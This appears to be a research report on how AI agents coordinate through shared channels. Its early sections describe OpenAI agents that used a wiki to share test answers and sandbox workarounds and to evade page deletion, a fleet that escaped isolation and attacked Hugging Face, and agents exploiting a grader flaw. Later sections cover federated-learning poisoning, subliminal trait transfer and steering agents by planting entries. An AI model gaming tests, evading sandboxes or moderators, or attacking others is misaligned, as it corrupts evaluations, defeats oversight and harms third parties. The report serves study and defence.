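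Sydney Von Arx and three other researchers reconstructed the episode from the site's records and published their account on 4 September as collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. They date the first successful edit to 24 May. At first the agents mostly posted lists of useful links. On 16 June activity jumped, and the agents began to address one another directly. They wrote down the questions they had been given and their answers. Xinhua's *Study says OpenAI-linked AI agents used wiki to communicate, collaborate* (2026) notes that agents who later received the same questions sometimes used those answers.

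The agents also shared ways around the limits of their sandboxes. On 20 June one posted a method, and 14 minutes later another reported that it had worked. When the site's moderator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, an agent noticed the order and made a backup page with a name starting with "ZZZ". Internet addresses linked to OpenAI first visited the wiki on 21 June. The agents' edits stopped abruptly the next day, apart from a few in early July.

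collusion.wiki counts about 18,000 posts. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that roughly half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. OpenAI has since confirmed the incident and classed it as misalignment, meaning that its systems failed to follow human intentions. Volunteers have looked for similar activity elsewhere and reported it on at least 14 websites, including a school chemistry class's wiki, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most of these finds are a handful of posts, and many remain unconfirmed.

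Von Arx and the others call their analysis preliminary. They could read what the agents posted but not the reasoning behind it, which OpenAI holds. They also could not tell whether OpenAI was testing the agents or training them. If OpenAI was training them, and runs that used the wiki earned higher scores, the training may have taught later versions of the model to look for places like the wiki.

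The answer-sharing counts as coordination under the definitions used here, not just correlated behaviour, because some agents' answers depended on what others had written. It also counts as collusion, because the agents gained at the expense of the company that relied on their scores.

### What the agents copied

The wiki stored every edit longer than 64 characters, so a researcher can reconstruct most of what an agent could have read before it wrote. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) used these stored edits to examine how much of the group's behaviour simple copying could explain. The study excluded accounts that never wrote on a page about the test questions, including 753 that spent one evening posting links. That left 1,201 usernames and 5,929 edits, almost all from 16 to 22 June.

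The typical username was active for about two hours, while the typical page stayed up for about fifteen days before the moderator deleted it, so one group of agents could pass information to the next only through the pages. The wiki had no useful index, and 88 per cent of its pages had no links pointing to them. A newcomer could create a page, guess the name of an existing one, or look at the list of recent changes.

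Most agents that joined an existing page picked one from the list of recent changes. A page's chance of being chosen was close to its share of the last 100 edits. Pages with many recent edits also tend to have had many visitors, so De Marzo and colleagues separated the two effects. Among pages with similar numbers of past visitors, a page with ten recent edits was about eight times as likely to be chosen as a page with one. The number of past visitors mattered much less when recent edits were similar. Each new edit puts a page back at the top of the list, so a few pages drew large crowds even if no agent preferred a crowded page.

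The agents also chose their own usernames, and built them from a small stock of pieces, as in "OpenAIResearchHelperMay08". The 1,201 names contain 4,128 pieces, but only 256 different ones. If a fifth of the latest 30 names contained "Scout", about a fifth of newcomers used it too. Names on the page where an agent first wrote predicted its own name better than names elsewhere on the site did. A simple model in which each newcomer copies 93 per cent of its pieces from recent names and invents the rest gives a similar spread of common and rare pieces. The similarity is a little less impressive than it looks, because the researchers chose the 93 per cent to match the number of different pieces and the count of the most common one.

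For wording, they compared 17 pairs of alternatives, such as "R4" and "#4" for the fourth round of a test. Let ρ be the share of form *A* among the uses already on the page. The probability that an agent writes *A* is then

P(*A* | ρ) = μ₁ + (1 − μ₁ − μ₂)ρ

The two floors, μ₁ and μ₂, represent habit. An agent that sees only the other form still writes *A* with probability μ₁, and one that sees only *A* still writes the other form with probability μ₂. If both were zero, the agent would write each form in proportion to what it saw.

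If "R4" is form *A*, the floors are 0.05 and 0.04, and eight of the ten earlier uses on a page are "R4", the next agent writes "R4" with probability 0.05 + 0.91 × 0.8, or about 78 per cent. If the page has only "#4", the probability is 5 per cent. The floors are higher for habits the model already has, such as capital letters and number formats. For these habits the two floors added up to 0.28 on average, compared with 0.09 for words coined on the wiki. For example, an agent that saw only "confirmed" in lower case still wrote it in capitals 14 per cent of the time.

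When the majority of uses on a page differed from the majority of recent uses across the site, agents followed the page 72 per cent of the time. Each page therefore tended to be internally consistent but different from its neighbours.

Some of these patterns could have arisen without copying. The name piece "OECD" became popular on 20 June, but the OECD was also one of the sources for the test questions, so some agents may have named themselves after their task. Similarly, a page could fill up with recent edits because many runs had just received the task it dealt with, and the next agent to arrive might have come for the same task rather than to follow the others. The coined words are better evidence of copying, because an agent is unlikely to produce an invented term it has never seen.

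### Why early writers could steer the group

De Marzo and colleagues consider this the most serious implication of their work. Someone can influence such a group just by writing on the page the next agents will read, without access to the models, their instructions or the computers that run them. It is best to write while the site is quiet, so that the entry is still near the top of the recent changes when the agents arrive. Human groups usually have older members who remember doing things differently, but each agent on the wiki started with no memory of the site.

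The formula gives a rough estimate of how long a planted form might last. Suppose each group of agents sees only what the previous group wrote, and somebody fills the pages with form *A* before the first group arrives. With the "R4" floors, *A*'s expected share is still 83 per cent in the fifth group, although without the planting it would settle at about 56. With two floors of 0.14, as for a habit like capital letters, it has dropped to 60 per cent by the fifth group, close to its natural level of 50. On the real wiki, agents could see older entries too, which should make a planted form fade more slowly. An attacker would want to plant new procedures and claims about the right answer, which are likely to behave more like coined words than like capital letters.

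Nobody tested this by planting an entry and watching what followed. The study shows which surroundings predict what agents write, but De Marzo and colleagues point out that the logs don't record what an agent read. A username also doesn't always correspond to one agent, since a run could rename itself and several runs sometimes used the same generic name. A planted "R4" is also harmless, and an agent might copy a label from a stranger without hesitation but still check a number.

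Agents don't always copy what they see. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, summarises a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on 71 mathematics problems and every accepted solution appeared in a shared library. Their instructions forbade cheating. After about an hour, with 37 problems solved, one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. Others saw its false proofs in the library, and within 27 minutes the grader had accepted false proofs for the remaining 34 problems. About 9 per cent of agents exploited the flaw, and another 5 per cent hesitated and then joined in, but 24 per cent refused and raised the alarm, and 62 per cent never noticed. Some of the agents that cheated took the accepted false proofs in the library as evidence that nobody enforced the rule.

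### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 another group of OpenAI agents did much more than share answers. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and intended to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them got past the restrictions and communicated through their own message board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Many had tasks that were impossible because of errors in the test, so they could pass only by cheating. Unlike the wiki agents, they had something like an organisation. One agent assigned work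 to hundreds of others, and some risked failing their own task by running experiments to help the group learn. The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools to read the material. According to collusion.wiki, this group was probably separate from the one on the wiki.

### What could play the wiki's part on a phone or in a home?

The wiki agents and the Hugging Face attackers ran in data centres, with tools and working time that an app's assistant on a phone doesn't normally have. None of these studies examined phones or household devices. They do help to identify what agents need in order to coordinate through a shared surface. One agent must be able to write to it and another to read it. The entry has to last until the second agent reads it, and that agent needs a reason to look.

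A calendar meets most of these conditions. Its entries have room for free text, last for years and often synchronise across a family's phones. Shared documents and photo folders are similar. Notifications are less suitable because they disappear quickly, and on Android an app can read other apps' notifications only if the owner has turned on a special setting. A home hub's list of schedules and device names could also hold traces, as it did for the charger and the heat pump. A thermostat setting is a trace too, but it can hold little more than a number.

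An assistant's own memory may be the closest parallel. Some assistants save notes about their user and load them at the start of later conversations. Each conversation resembles one of the wiki's short-lived agents, with the notes as its only link to earlier ones. Suppose an assistant fails to book a table because the restaurant's site asks for a membership number, then finds that the site accepts any eight digits and saves a note about it. Every later conversation on that phone can use the trick, but a tester who starts with a new phone and an empty memory would not see it.

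Phone operating systems block many of the ways agents in different apps could leave traces for one another. Android and Apple's iOS give each app storage that other apps can't open, and keep apps out of one another's working memory. An app needs the owner's permission to read the calendar. On Android, AICore also stops two apps from leaving each other messages through their shared copy of Gemini Nano.

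These protections control which apps can reach which data, but they don't assess what an entry is for. Once the owner has let one assistant edit the calendar and another read it, the system has no basis for blocking a note that passes from one to the other, because both are doing what the owner allowed. OpenAI's agents had to find a way around a ban on writing, but an assistant that manages a calendar writes to it as part of its job. Interfaces such as AppFunctions, which let apps offer their data and tools to agents, will probably create more places where one agent can read what another has left.

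People outside the home can often write to these surfaces too. Many calendars display an invitation before the owner has accepted it, so a stranger could be the early writer that De Marzo and colleagues worry about. A single calendar reaches only a few devices, so a trace meant to reach a large part of a fleet would have to be somewhere many agents look, such as a popular web page, a shared document or a product review. An on-device agent that can browse and fill in forms could read and write there, and isolating apps on the phone would not stop it, because the surface is on someone else's server.

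Most agents on phones would have little reason to take part. The wiki was useful because hundreds of agents were answering the same questions under time pressure, so an answer that helped one helped the others. A phone assistant booking a dentist's appointment gains nothing from notes about a stranger's booking. The incentive is stronger where many devices repeatedly face the same obstacle, such as a website that blocks automated bookings or an energy tariff with a loophole. Assistants might then benefit from one another's notes, as the agents on the wiki did.

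Such an episode could also be harder to study. The wiki's software kept the text of most of the deleted pages, and the wiki's operator helped the researchers recover them. A household calendar has no comparable public history, and the relevant entries might be spread over thousands of homes, with a few lines in each.

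## Can shared training updates spread a behaviour from one device to the rest?

A calendar entry affects only the agents that read it, but what happens on one phone could affect millions of others if training on its data changes a model they download. Federated learning, which Google researchers introduced in 2016, is the best-known way for devices to change a shared model.

It works in rounds. A server picks some of the participating devices, called clients, and sends them the current model. Each client trains its copy briefly on local data, which alters the weights a little, and returns the change. The server averages the changes, adds the result to the model and begins the next round with a new selection of clients. If θ is the current model and Δₖ is the change that client *k* returns, the new model is

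θ′ = θ + Σₖ *pₖ*Δₖ

The shares *pₖ* add up to 1, and a client that trained on more examples usually gets a larger share. Engineers call this federated averaging. With large language models, clients normally train and return only a LoRA adapter, because the full weights would be too big to send back and forth.

Suppose 100 clients contribute equally to an average, and consider one way the model can change, such as how readily a keyboard suggests "cheers" instead of "thanks". If one client shifts its copy by 1 towards "cheers" and the others don't shift, the average moves by 0.01. If 40 clients make the same shift, it moves by 0.4. Unrelated shifts tend to cancel. If all 100 clients each shift by 1 in a random direction, the average typically moves by about 1/√100, or 0.1. One client's 0.01 would be lost in that noise, but the 0.4 from 40 clients would stand out.

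The gap between the effect of one device and that of a shared habit widens as more devices take part. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google combined updates from 6,500 devices in each round when it trained models for Gboard, its Android keyboard. At that size, one device moves the average by 0.00015 and random shifts across all the devices move it by about 0.012, while a habit shared by 40 per cent of devices still moves it by 0.4. Averaging therefore removes behaviour peculiar to one device but keeps behaviour that many devices share, even if it is unwanted.

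A persistent client could have more influence. If one client in 100 took part in every round, and nothing in the other clients' data opposed it, the model would move 1 per cent of the remaining distance towards that client's behaviour each time. After 100 rounds it would have gone 63 per cent of the way. Google's current system limits this repetition. When it trained an English keyboard model over 5,000 rounds, no device's data counted in more than three rounds. Google also uses differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that the finished model depends very little on any one person's data. Neither measure does much to stop a behaviour shared by many devices.

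### What secure aggregation hides

A client's update can reveal information about the client's training data. Secure aggregation is a set of cryptographic methods that let a server compute the sum of many updates without access to any individual update.

Suppose one phone's update is 3 and another's is 5. The phones agree on a secret random number, say 70. The first phone adds it and sends 73, and the second subtracts it and sends −65. Neither number reveals that phone's update, but the two still add up to 8.

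Real protocols do this for long lists of numbers and many phones, some of which lose their connection halfway. Gascón and Raykova (2026) explain in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* that Google has deployed two generations of these protocols, but their use was limited because phones had to stay online for several exchanges. Google's newer protocol needs one encrypted message from each phone. The server adds the messages while they are encrypted, and a small committee of phones helps it decrypt the total. Google developed it to gather statistics on how well features such as Android's on-device safety checks work, not to train models.

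Because of this privacy, the server can't identify each client's contribution. If a round produces a worse model, engineers can test it and decline to release it, but they can't trace the damage to particular clients or exclude them.

In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) simulated federated training of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with visible updates. Some clients deliberately trained on harmful material. On one mix of data, an automatic judge rated 75.8 per cent of the final model's answers safe when every client was honest, 20.8 per cent when a fifth of the clients were malicious, and 14.8 per cent when 30 per cent were malicious. Seven established methods for protecting the average of the clients' updates from bad ones raised that last figure to 20.6 per cent at best.

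Tao and colleagues' defence raised it to 77.1 per cent. They found that harmful and harmless updates differ in the adapter's first layer, so a simple classifier, trained beforehand on labelled examples, can tell them apart. The server then gives suspicious clients less weight in the average. In the most successful version, each client also trains an extra adapter used only for inspection. The defence requires the server to inspect each client separately, which ordinary secure aggregation prevents.

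### Which consumer models learn from people's devices?

Google has used the original form of federated learning on Android for next-word prediction, emoji suggestions, text selection and short suggested replies. Apple built its own system, which contributed to Siri's personalised speech recognition and the iPhone's QuickType keyboard. Daly and colleagues list all of these uses, which involve small, specialised models.

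For years Gboard's training also relied on secure aggregation, as Google Research described in *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024). Google has now put a different system into production, in which phones encrypt and upload their training data instead of computing updates. A program then trains the model inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a server designed to stop even the server's operator from reading the data. Before uploading, each phone checks a public log of the programs that are allowed to use its data.

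Google still calls this federated learning, under a broader definition it adopted in 2024. The method falls outside the definition used here because the raw data leaves the phone, although encrypted. This makes little difference to the spread of behaviour, since data from many phones still shapes one model that is sent back to all of them.

The new system does change whose data influences the model. When Google trained a Japanese keyboard model the old way, 8.5 million of the 35.5 million available devices contributed over 38 days. The server was more likely to pick devices that were available often or at unpopular hours, so a habit common among their owners would have had extra influence. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all evenly.

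So far Google has used it for models of up to 10 million parameters. Apple's smaller on-device language model has 3 billion, 300 times as many. The older method had a similar limit. Production systems that combined federated learning with differential privacy on phones could reliably train only models of about 10 million parameters, according to *Synthesizing and Adapting Error Correction Data for Mobile Large Language Model Applications* (2025).

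The language models on phones therefore seem to learn in other ways. Apple rules out training its foundation models on users' interactions. Google's *About Android AICore* doesn't mention phones sending updates back. That isn't an explicit denial, but together with the size limit it makes federated training of Gemini Nano unlikely. Google Research's *Synthetic and federated* describes two kinds of model in Gboard, small ones that complete and correct words, which Google adapts through federated learning, and a large language model for proofreading.

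People's devices can still influence a large model indirectly. In 2025 Apple described a way to make its artificial data more realistic, as MacRumors reported in *Here's How Apple is Working to Improve Apple Intelligence* (2025). Apple writes artificial messages, phones compare them locally with real ones, and Apple collects only anonymised trends. A trend has to be widespread to show up in such statistics, so this method also favours common habits.

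### When ordinary data makes a model less safe

Unsafe behaviour can enter an average of training updates even when no client is malicious. People's private messages contain insults, threats and dangerous advice that a company would remove from its own training data. In *FedDetox*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated the effect of such material on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an open 1.5-billion-parameter language model that already had some training in refusing harmful requests.

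Ten simulated clients held about 16,000 prompts between them, 40 per cent of them harmful. In each of 100 rounds, two clients each trained a LoRA adapter and the server averaged the results. The clients used direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. In the harmful examples, the unsafe answer was the preferred one.

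Zhu and colleagues also tested a remedy, a 25-million-parameter classifier that runs on each client. When it flags a prompt as unsafe, the client marks a refusal as the preferred answer and the unsafe reply as the rejected one. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded.

| Test | Original model | After training on mixed data | With the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests (AdvBench) | 10.8 | 30.8 | 14.0 |
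| Unsafe prompts from XSTest | 24.0 | 44.0 | 25.0 |
| Fixed role-play tricks (DAN) | 83.6 | 78.5 | 74.8 |
| Requests rewritten until they work (TAP) | 67.0 | 77.0 | 61.0 |

The highest failure rate that Zhu and colleagues attribute to the damage is 77.0 per cent on TAP, but the original model already failed 67.0 per cent of the time. That is a difference of only ten questions out of 100. The failure rate on plain requests nearly tripled, which is better evidence that training weakened the model's refusals. On the role-play tricks, the damaged model failed slightly less often than the original.

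Replacing unsafe answers worked better than deleting them. With deletion, 25.6 per cent of the plain requests still succeeded. But the classifier didn't undo all the damage. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, the model scored 45.8 per cent after federated training on harmless data alone and 33.9 per cent after training on the mixed data. The classifier raised the lower score only to 38.9 per cent.

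The simulation ran on data-centre processors, and the harmful examples came from research collections, some with their labels reversed, not from people's phones. Forty per cent is also a lot of harmful data. With only two clients in a round, each contributes about half of the average, so their updates cancel out much less than in a group of 6,500. A larger group would dilute one person's unusual messages, but not a kind of unsafe text found on a large share of phones, and clients with clean data would receive the damaged model too.

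### How number sequences can carry a preference

A classifier can remove harmful text only if the text looks harmful. Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait from one model to another through outputs that seem unrelated to the trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered it in 2025 and described it in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (*Nature*, April 2026).

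In their basic experiment, Cloud and colleagues told one copy of a model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait and trained a second copy, the student, on what remained. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal more often, although its new training data contained only numbers. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Other researchers later found it in a 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma, which is about the size of the larger model that Chrome downloads.

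Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps to explain it, and a simplified version is short. Let δ be a small change in weights that turns a base model into the teacher. Let *J* be the matrix that records how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the base model's by about *J*δ. A student that starts as a copy of the base model and takes one small training step towards those outputs changes its weights by about η*J*ᵀ*J*δ, where η is the size of the step. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

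δ · (η*J*ᵀ*J*δ) = η‖*J*δ‖² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the step moves the student towards the teacher or, at worst, brings it no nearer. This is true whatever the outputs are about, but the two models must start from the same weights, because the same change δ would have a different effect in another model. The theorem explains the owl experiment only loosely, since that teacher was given an instruction rather than altered weights.

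Subliminal learning can be fragile in practice. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nief and colleagues found the trait appears only when the student's test prompts share some context with its training prompts. The title of Nief and colleagues' paper suggests that subliminal learning depends on LoRA. If so, that would limit the effect in general but offer little reassurance about phones, whose adapters use LoRA.

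The student may also pick up a different trait from the one its teacher had. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers one of 30 favourite colours, animals or cities and measured how much more likely each of the 30 answers became in the student. In 678 of 900 cases, another answer gained more than the teacher's own. For example, a teacher that favoured emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" more than that of "emerald". A tester who checked only for emerald might conclude that the teacher had little effect on the student.

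### Combining several models through random numbers

*Distributed Subliminal Learning* (Fenoglio, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) uses this side effect to combine what several models have learned. Each participant trains a copy of a common base model, uses it to continue sequences of random numbers, and sends only the continuations to a coordinator. The coordinator trains a fresh copy of the base model on everything it receives.

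In one test, three participants trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to give the cat as their favourite animal, pasta as their favourite food and the maple as their favourite tree. Each sent 40,000 continuations. On average, the combined model gave the three favourites 94.56 percentage points more often than the base model did. When the researchers averaged the participants' adapters instead, the gain was 87.76 points. The separately trained models had gained 97.54 points, so the combined model kept nearly all of the effect.

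In the second test, which involved a skill, ten participants each trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 4,000 school-level maths problems and sent 12,000 number continuations. The base model answered 10.2 per cent of new problems correctly and the combined model 32.2 per cent, a gain of 22.0 points. Averaging the adapters instead gained only 0.6 points. One likely reason is that the researchers averaged the adapters' two matrices, *B* and *A*, separately, and the product of those averages is not the average of the products.

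Something useful passed through the numbers, but some of the 22-point gain in maths may reflect better presentation rather than mathematical skill. The model's starting score was only 10.2, whereas Zhu and colleagues measured 60.7 per cent on the same test for what appears to be the same base model. This suggests that the model often failed at first for reasons other than poor arithmetic, such as writing answers in a form that the scoring program didn't recognise.

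All participants in both tests started from the same base model, and it is not known whether the method works without a shared one. The language models were also combined only once. Fenoglio and colleagues tried repeated rounds, as in ordinary federated learning, only with image classifiers. With 20 clients, the method reached 96.83 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 97.34 per cent for federated averaging, while sending about a ninth as much data.

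Copies of Gemini Nano on different phones share a starting point, but a phone that only reads another phone's output doesn't learn in this way, because its weights stay fixed. Somebody has to train a model on that output, which for now would normally happen in a vendor's data centre. Vendors do train on model-written text. Apple lists synthetic data among the sources for its five 2026 models, which all derive from a common foundation. If one model in such a family acquired an unwanted trait and then wrote training data for another, the trait might pass to the second model and reach every phone with the next download. The models' different architectures could prevent this, since the theorem assumes matching weights.

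### Looking for a trait that nobody has named

Most defences against subliminal learning require an inspector to know which trait to look for. Egan and colleagues developed a method called STIFLE that works without this knowledge. It assumes a teacher's trait affects everything the teacher writes in much the same way, while useful skills vary from task to task.

The inspector has the suspect teacher write several datasets on different subjects, trains a fresh copy of the base model on each, and records how the weights change. Suppose that in three such runs the change along a trait's direction is 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1, and the change along a skill's direction is 2, 6 and 10. The averages are 1 for the trait and 6 for the skill, so a plain average of the updates would point mostly towards the skill. But the trait's variance is 0.02 and the skill's is about 10.7. Dividing each average by its variance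 gives 50 for the trait and about 0.6 for the skill, so the result points mostly towards the trait. The full method does the same for many directions at once. If Δ̄ is the average update and *S* is the matrix describing how the updates vary around it, the estimated trait direction is *S*⁻¹Δ̄, scaled to length 1.

Egan and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with preferences for various animals, using ten kinds of data, including numbers, computer code, lists of names and news summaries. They estimated the direction from nine kinds and removed it from the model trained on the tenth. In the cases they examined, they could remove enough of it to eliminate the preference without reducing the model's performance on the task. When they instead moved the model far in the same direction, it began to mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as one about the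 capital of France. An inspector could use this method to discover what the trait is.

The method always returns some direction, even if there is no trait to find, so a person still has to interpret the result. Egan and colleagues also gave the teacher the same instruction for every task, so they have not tested traits that appear only under certain conditions. Those would be harder to find because they might affect only some datasets.

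A vendor could run this check on its own training data without looking at anyone's phone. Applying it to federated learning would be harder because secure aggregation would hide the separate updates that the method compares. Even if the updates were visible, they would come from thousands of different people rather than one teacher, so a consistent direction might reflect something most of those people have in common.

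### Do shared updates let devices coordinate?

Shared updates might spread traits between devices, make devices more alike, or let them coordinate. These three claims are easy to confuse, but the evidence for each is very different.

Updates make devices more alike because every device that installs a new model gets the same weights, whether these came from federated averaging or entirely from the vendor's data centre. The devices don't become alike immediately or completely, since an Android phone keeps the old version for up to three days and can return to it if the new one fails. But the similarity matters when millions of devices draw on the same power supply or server.

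Simulations give good evidence that updates can spread traits under certain conditions. In FedDetox, a large share of the data carried the unsafe behaviour. In Distributed Subliminal Learning, a few participants sent thousands of outputs to a coordinator that deliberately trained on them. One ordinary phone among 6,500 has almost no chance of passing a behaviour to the rest. For the language models now on phones, a mistake in the vendor's own training is a more plausible source of a shared unwanted trait than anything that happens on a user's device.

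The claim about coordination has the least support. Suppose thousands of home chargers helped train a shared model last month and now run it with fixed weights. Their shared training makes their behaviour correlated, but what one charger does tonight doesn't affect the others unless they can sense one another, for example through the street's voltage.

Phones could slowly come to coordinate over several rounds of training. If a keyboard suggests "cheers" more often, people may accept it, and their messages then become training data for the next model. What one phone suggests this month would affect what another suggests later, much as the street's batteries influenced one another through the electricity tariff. Google's new system took three weeks to train its English keyboard model, so phones couldn't use this loop to respond to events as they happen.

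Researchers have also shown that federated training can carry deliberate messages between clients. The experimenters chose the sender, the receiver and the message, so their results don't show that models would discover such a channel by themselves. As with the charger and heat pump trained together, the risk would be greater if a manufacturer used federated learning to reward devices for a joint result. A signalling rule that helped in a few thousand homes could then survive the averaging and reach all the others in the next update.

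## Do many copies of one model act together with no link between them?

An update can give millions of devices the same weights within days, but that alone doesn't make them act at the same moment. The street's 100 batteries all charged at midnight because they applied the same rule to the same tariff. If the rule had been to pick a starting hour at random, their charging would have been spread across the night, even though they ran identical software. The risk depends on how closely the devices' choices match, and in a large fleet even a slight correlation is enough to cause trouble.

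Suppose each of *N* devices either draws one unit of power in a given hour or draws none. Let *Xᵢ* be 1 if device *i* draws power and 0 if it doesn't, let *p* be the probability that it does, and let *r* be the correlation between any two devices. Each *Xᵢ* has variance *p*(1 − *p*), and each pair has covariance *rp*(1 − *p*). The variance of total demand *A* is the sum of the *N* variances and the covariances of all *N*(*N* − 1) ordered pairs:

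Var(*A*) = *Np*(1 − *p*) + *N*(*N* − 1)*rp*(1 − *p*) = *Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*r*]

If 1,000 car chargers each run with probability 0.3 on a network with room for 350, average demand is 300 whatever the correlation *r* between chargers. If *r* is 0, the variance is 210 and the standard deviation is about 14.5. If *r* is 0.1, the variance is 210 × 100.9 and the standard deviation is about 146.

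A normal curve gives a rough estimate of how often demand exceeds 350:

P(*A* > 350) ≈ 1 − Φ((350 − 300)/σ)

Here σ is the standard deviation and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With no correlation, 350 is 3.45 standard deviations above the average, and demand exceeds it in about one hour in 3,500, or once every five months. With a correlation of 0.1, 350 is only 0.34 standard deviations above the average, and demand exceeds it in more than one hour in three.

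| Correlation *r* | Standard deviation | Chance of exceeding 350 | Independent devices with the same relative variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.5 | 0.03% | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 48 | 15% | 91 |
| 0.1 | 146 | 37% | 10 |

The normal curve approximates total demand well when devices act independently, but may not when they are correlated. If the chargers' shared probability of running varies from hour to hour (following a beta distribution with the same average and correlation), demand exceeds 350 in 34 per cent of hours, compared with 37 per cent under the normal curve. The difference is larger if a common signal switches all the chargers on or off together in one hour out of ten, with a 30 per cent chance of "on", and they act independently in the other nine. The correlation is again 0.1, but demand exceeds 350 in only about 3 per cent of hours, and in almost all of those hours all 1,000 chargers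 are running. The same variance can therefore mean frequent moderate overloads or rare extreme ones.

If chargers chose independently, the share running at any moment would vary less as the fleet grew. But with a correlation of 0.1 between their choices, that share still has a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points in a fleet of a million.

### Peaks that real devices have created

Electrical engineers count on households not all using power at once. Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition*, set out a rule from 1964 for sizing the transformer that serves a group of homes. Each home adds

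*q̄ᵢ* + λ*Kᵢσᵢ*

to the capacity the group needs, where *q̄ᵢ* is its average peak demand, *σᵢ* is the irregularity of that demand, *Kᵢ* reflects how far its irregularities coincide with the neighbours', and λ is a safety margin. A car charger raises *σᵢ* because it can draw 5 to 12 kilowatts. Cheap charging hours can raise *Kᵢ* too.

Bailey and colleagues ran a field experiment with 202 electric cars in Alberta, Canada, in the second half of 2023. Some owners earned 3.5 cents per kilowatt-hour for charging at home between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. or between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. Others earned the same rate at any hour but let software stagger their charging, and a control group charged as usual. The researchers then added up the charging of ten cars at a time, as if the ten shared one transformer.

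The off-peak reward moved charging out of the evening, as intended, but created new and larger peaks in the cheap hours. Groups with this reward exceeded their transformer's capacity more than twice as often as they had during the evening peaks before the experiment. With staggered charging, evening overloads fell without a matching rise at other times. The cars and charging times were real, but the transformers were hypothetical, and the analysis assumed a street with an electric car at every home. The cars were of more than one make, so a shared incentive can make devices act at the same time even without shared software.

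Other studies have metered real networks and homes. *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks* (Hirth, 2026) reviews 44 studies of price-responsive charging, including six based on field experiments or meter data. Five of those six found a new peak. In Danish data, 76 per cent of the hours when load exceeded a transformer's capacity fell in the cheap night-time period. A second review, *The overlooked price feedback* (Hirth, 2026), includes a British trial of 708 home batteries on a tariff that was cheapest from 2 to 5 a.m. The average home's demand peaked at 2 a.m., about 40 per cent above its old evening peak.

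Factory settings can have the same effect as a tariff. Many thermostats turn the heating down at night and up again before people wake. If every home keeps a default of 6 a.m., demand on the grid spikes, as Cornell University engineer Max Zhang explains in IoT M2M Council's *Smart thermostats strain electricity grids*. Zhang told Utility Dive that heat pumps were still too rare for this to be a problem.

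None of these peaks required a language model, messages between devices, or any aim beyond a low bill and a warm house. An electrical transformer's wear depends on the total load, but each device responds only to its owner's schedule and costs. *Why Smart Appliances May Result in a Stupid Energy Grid?* (2017) points out that if 1 per cent of appliances avoid the expensive evening hour, the peak falls, but the same selfish rule can cause problems once many appliances follow it.

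Market prices can counteract this. When many cars charge in the cheapest hour, they raise that hour's wholesale price, which makes other hours more attractive. The shared price therefore coordinates the cars, in this case beneficially. Hirth simulated 100 German households, half of them with cars that charged and discharged according to price. With fixed prices, the local peak rose by 260 per cent, after an adjustment for the extra electricity the cars used. When prices responded to the cars, it rose by 5 per cent.

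The result depends on electricity retailers correctly predicting what their customers' cars will do, and Hirth notes anecdotal evidence that they currently don't. It also depends on cars being spread evenly across the country. If the rest of the country has only half as many cars per household as the local network, the local peak rises by 42 per cent, because demand from one neighbourhood barely changes the national price. Under a night tariff with fixed hours, like the one in the British trial, the price doesn't respond to demand during the night.

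Britain requires a simpler precaution. Under *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021*, a charger must by default wait a random time of up to ten minutes before it switches on or off, and it must be capable of waiting up to 30. The law firm CMS explains in *The future is smart* that this reduces the risk to the grid when many chargers switch at once. The delay makes the change in demand more gradual but does little to lower the peak. If every car starts within ten minutes and charges for three hours, they all charge together for at least two hours and fifty minutes.

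### Do language models spread out or crowd together?

A language model usually chooses its words with some randomness, so copies of it could in principle spread out across different choices. Researchers test this with the El Farol problem, which the economist Brian Arthur based on a bar in Santa Fe. A hundred people each want to go on Thursday, but the bar is pleasant only if at most 60 turn up, and each must decide without knowing what the others will do. *Statistical Mechanics of Competitive Resource Allocation using Agent-based Models* (2013) explains that people who use different crude forecasting rules can fill the bar to about the right level on average. A forecast that everyone shares will be wrong, because if all 100 expect a quiet night, they all go and the bar is crowded.

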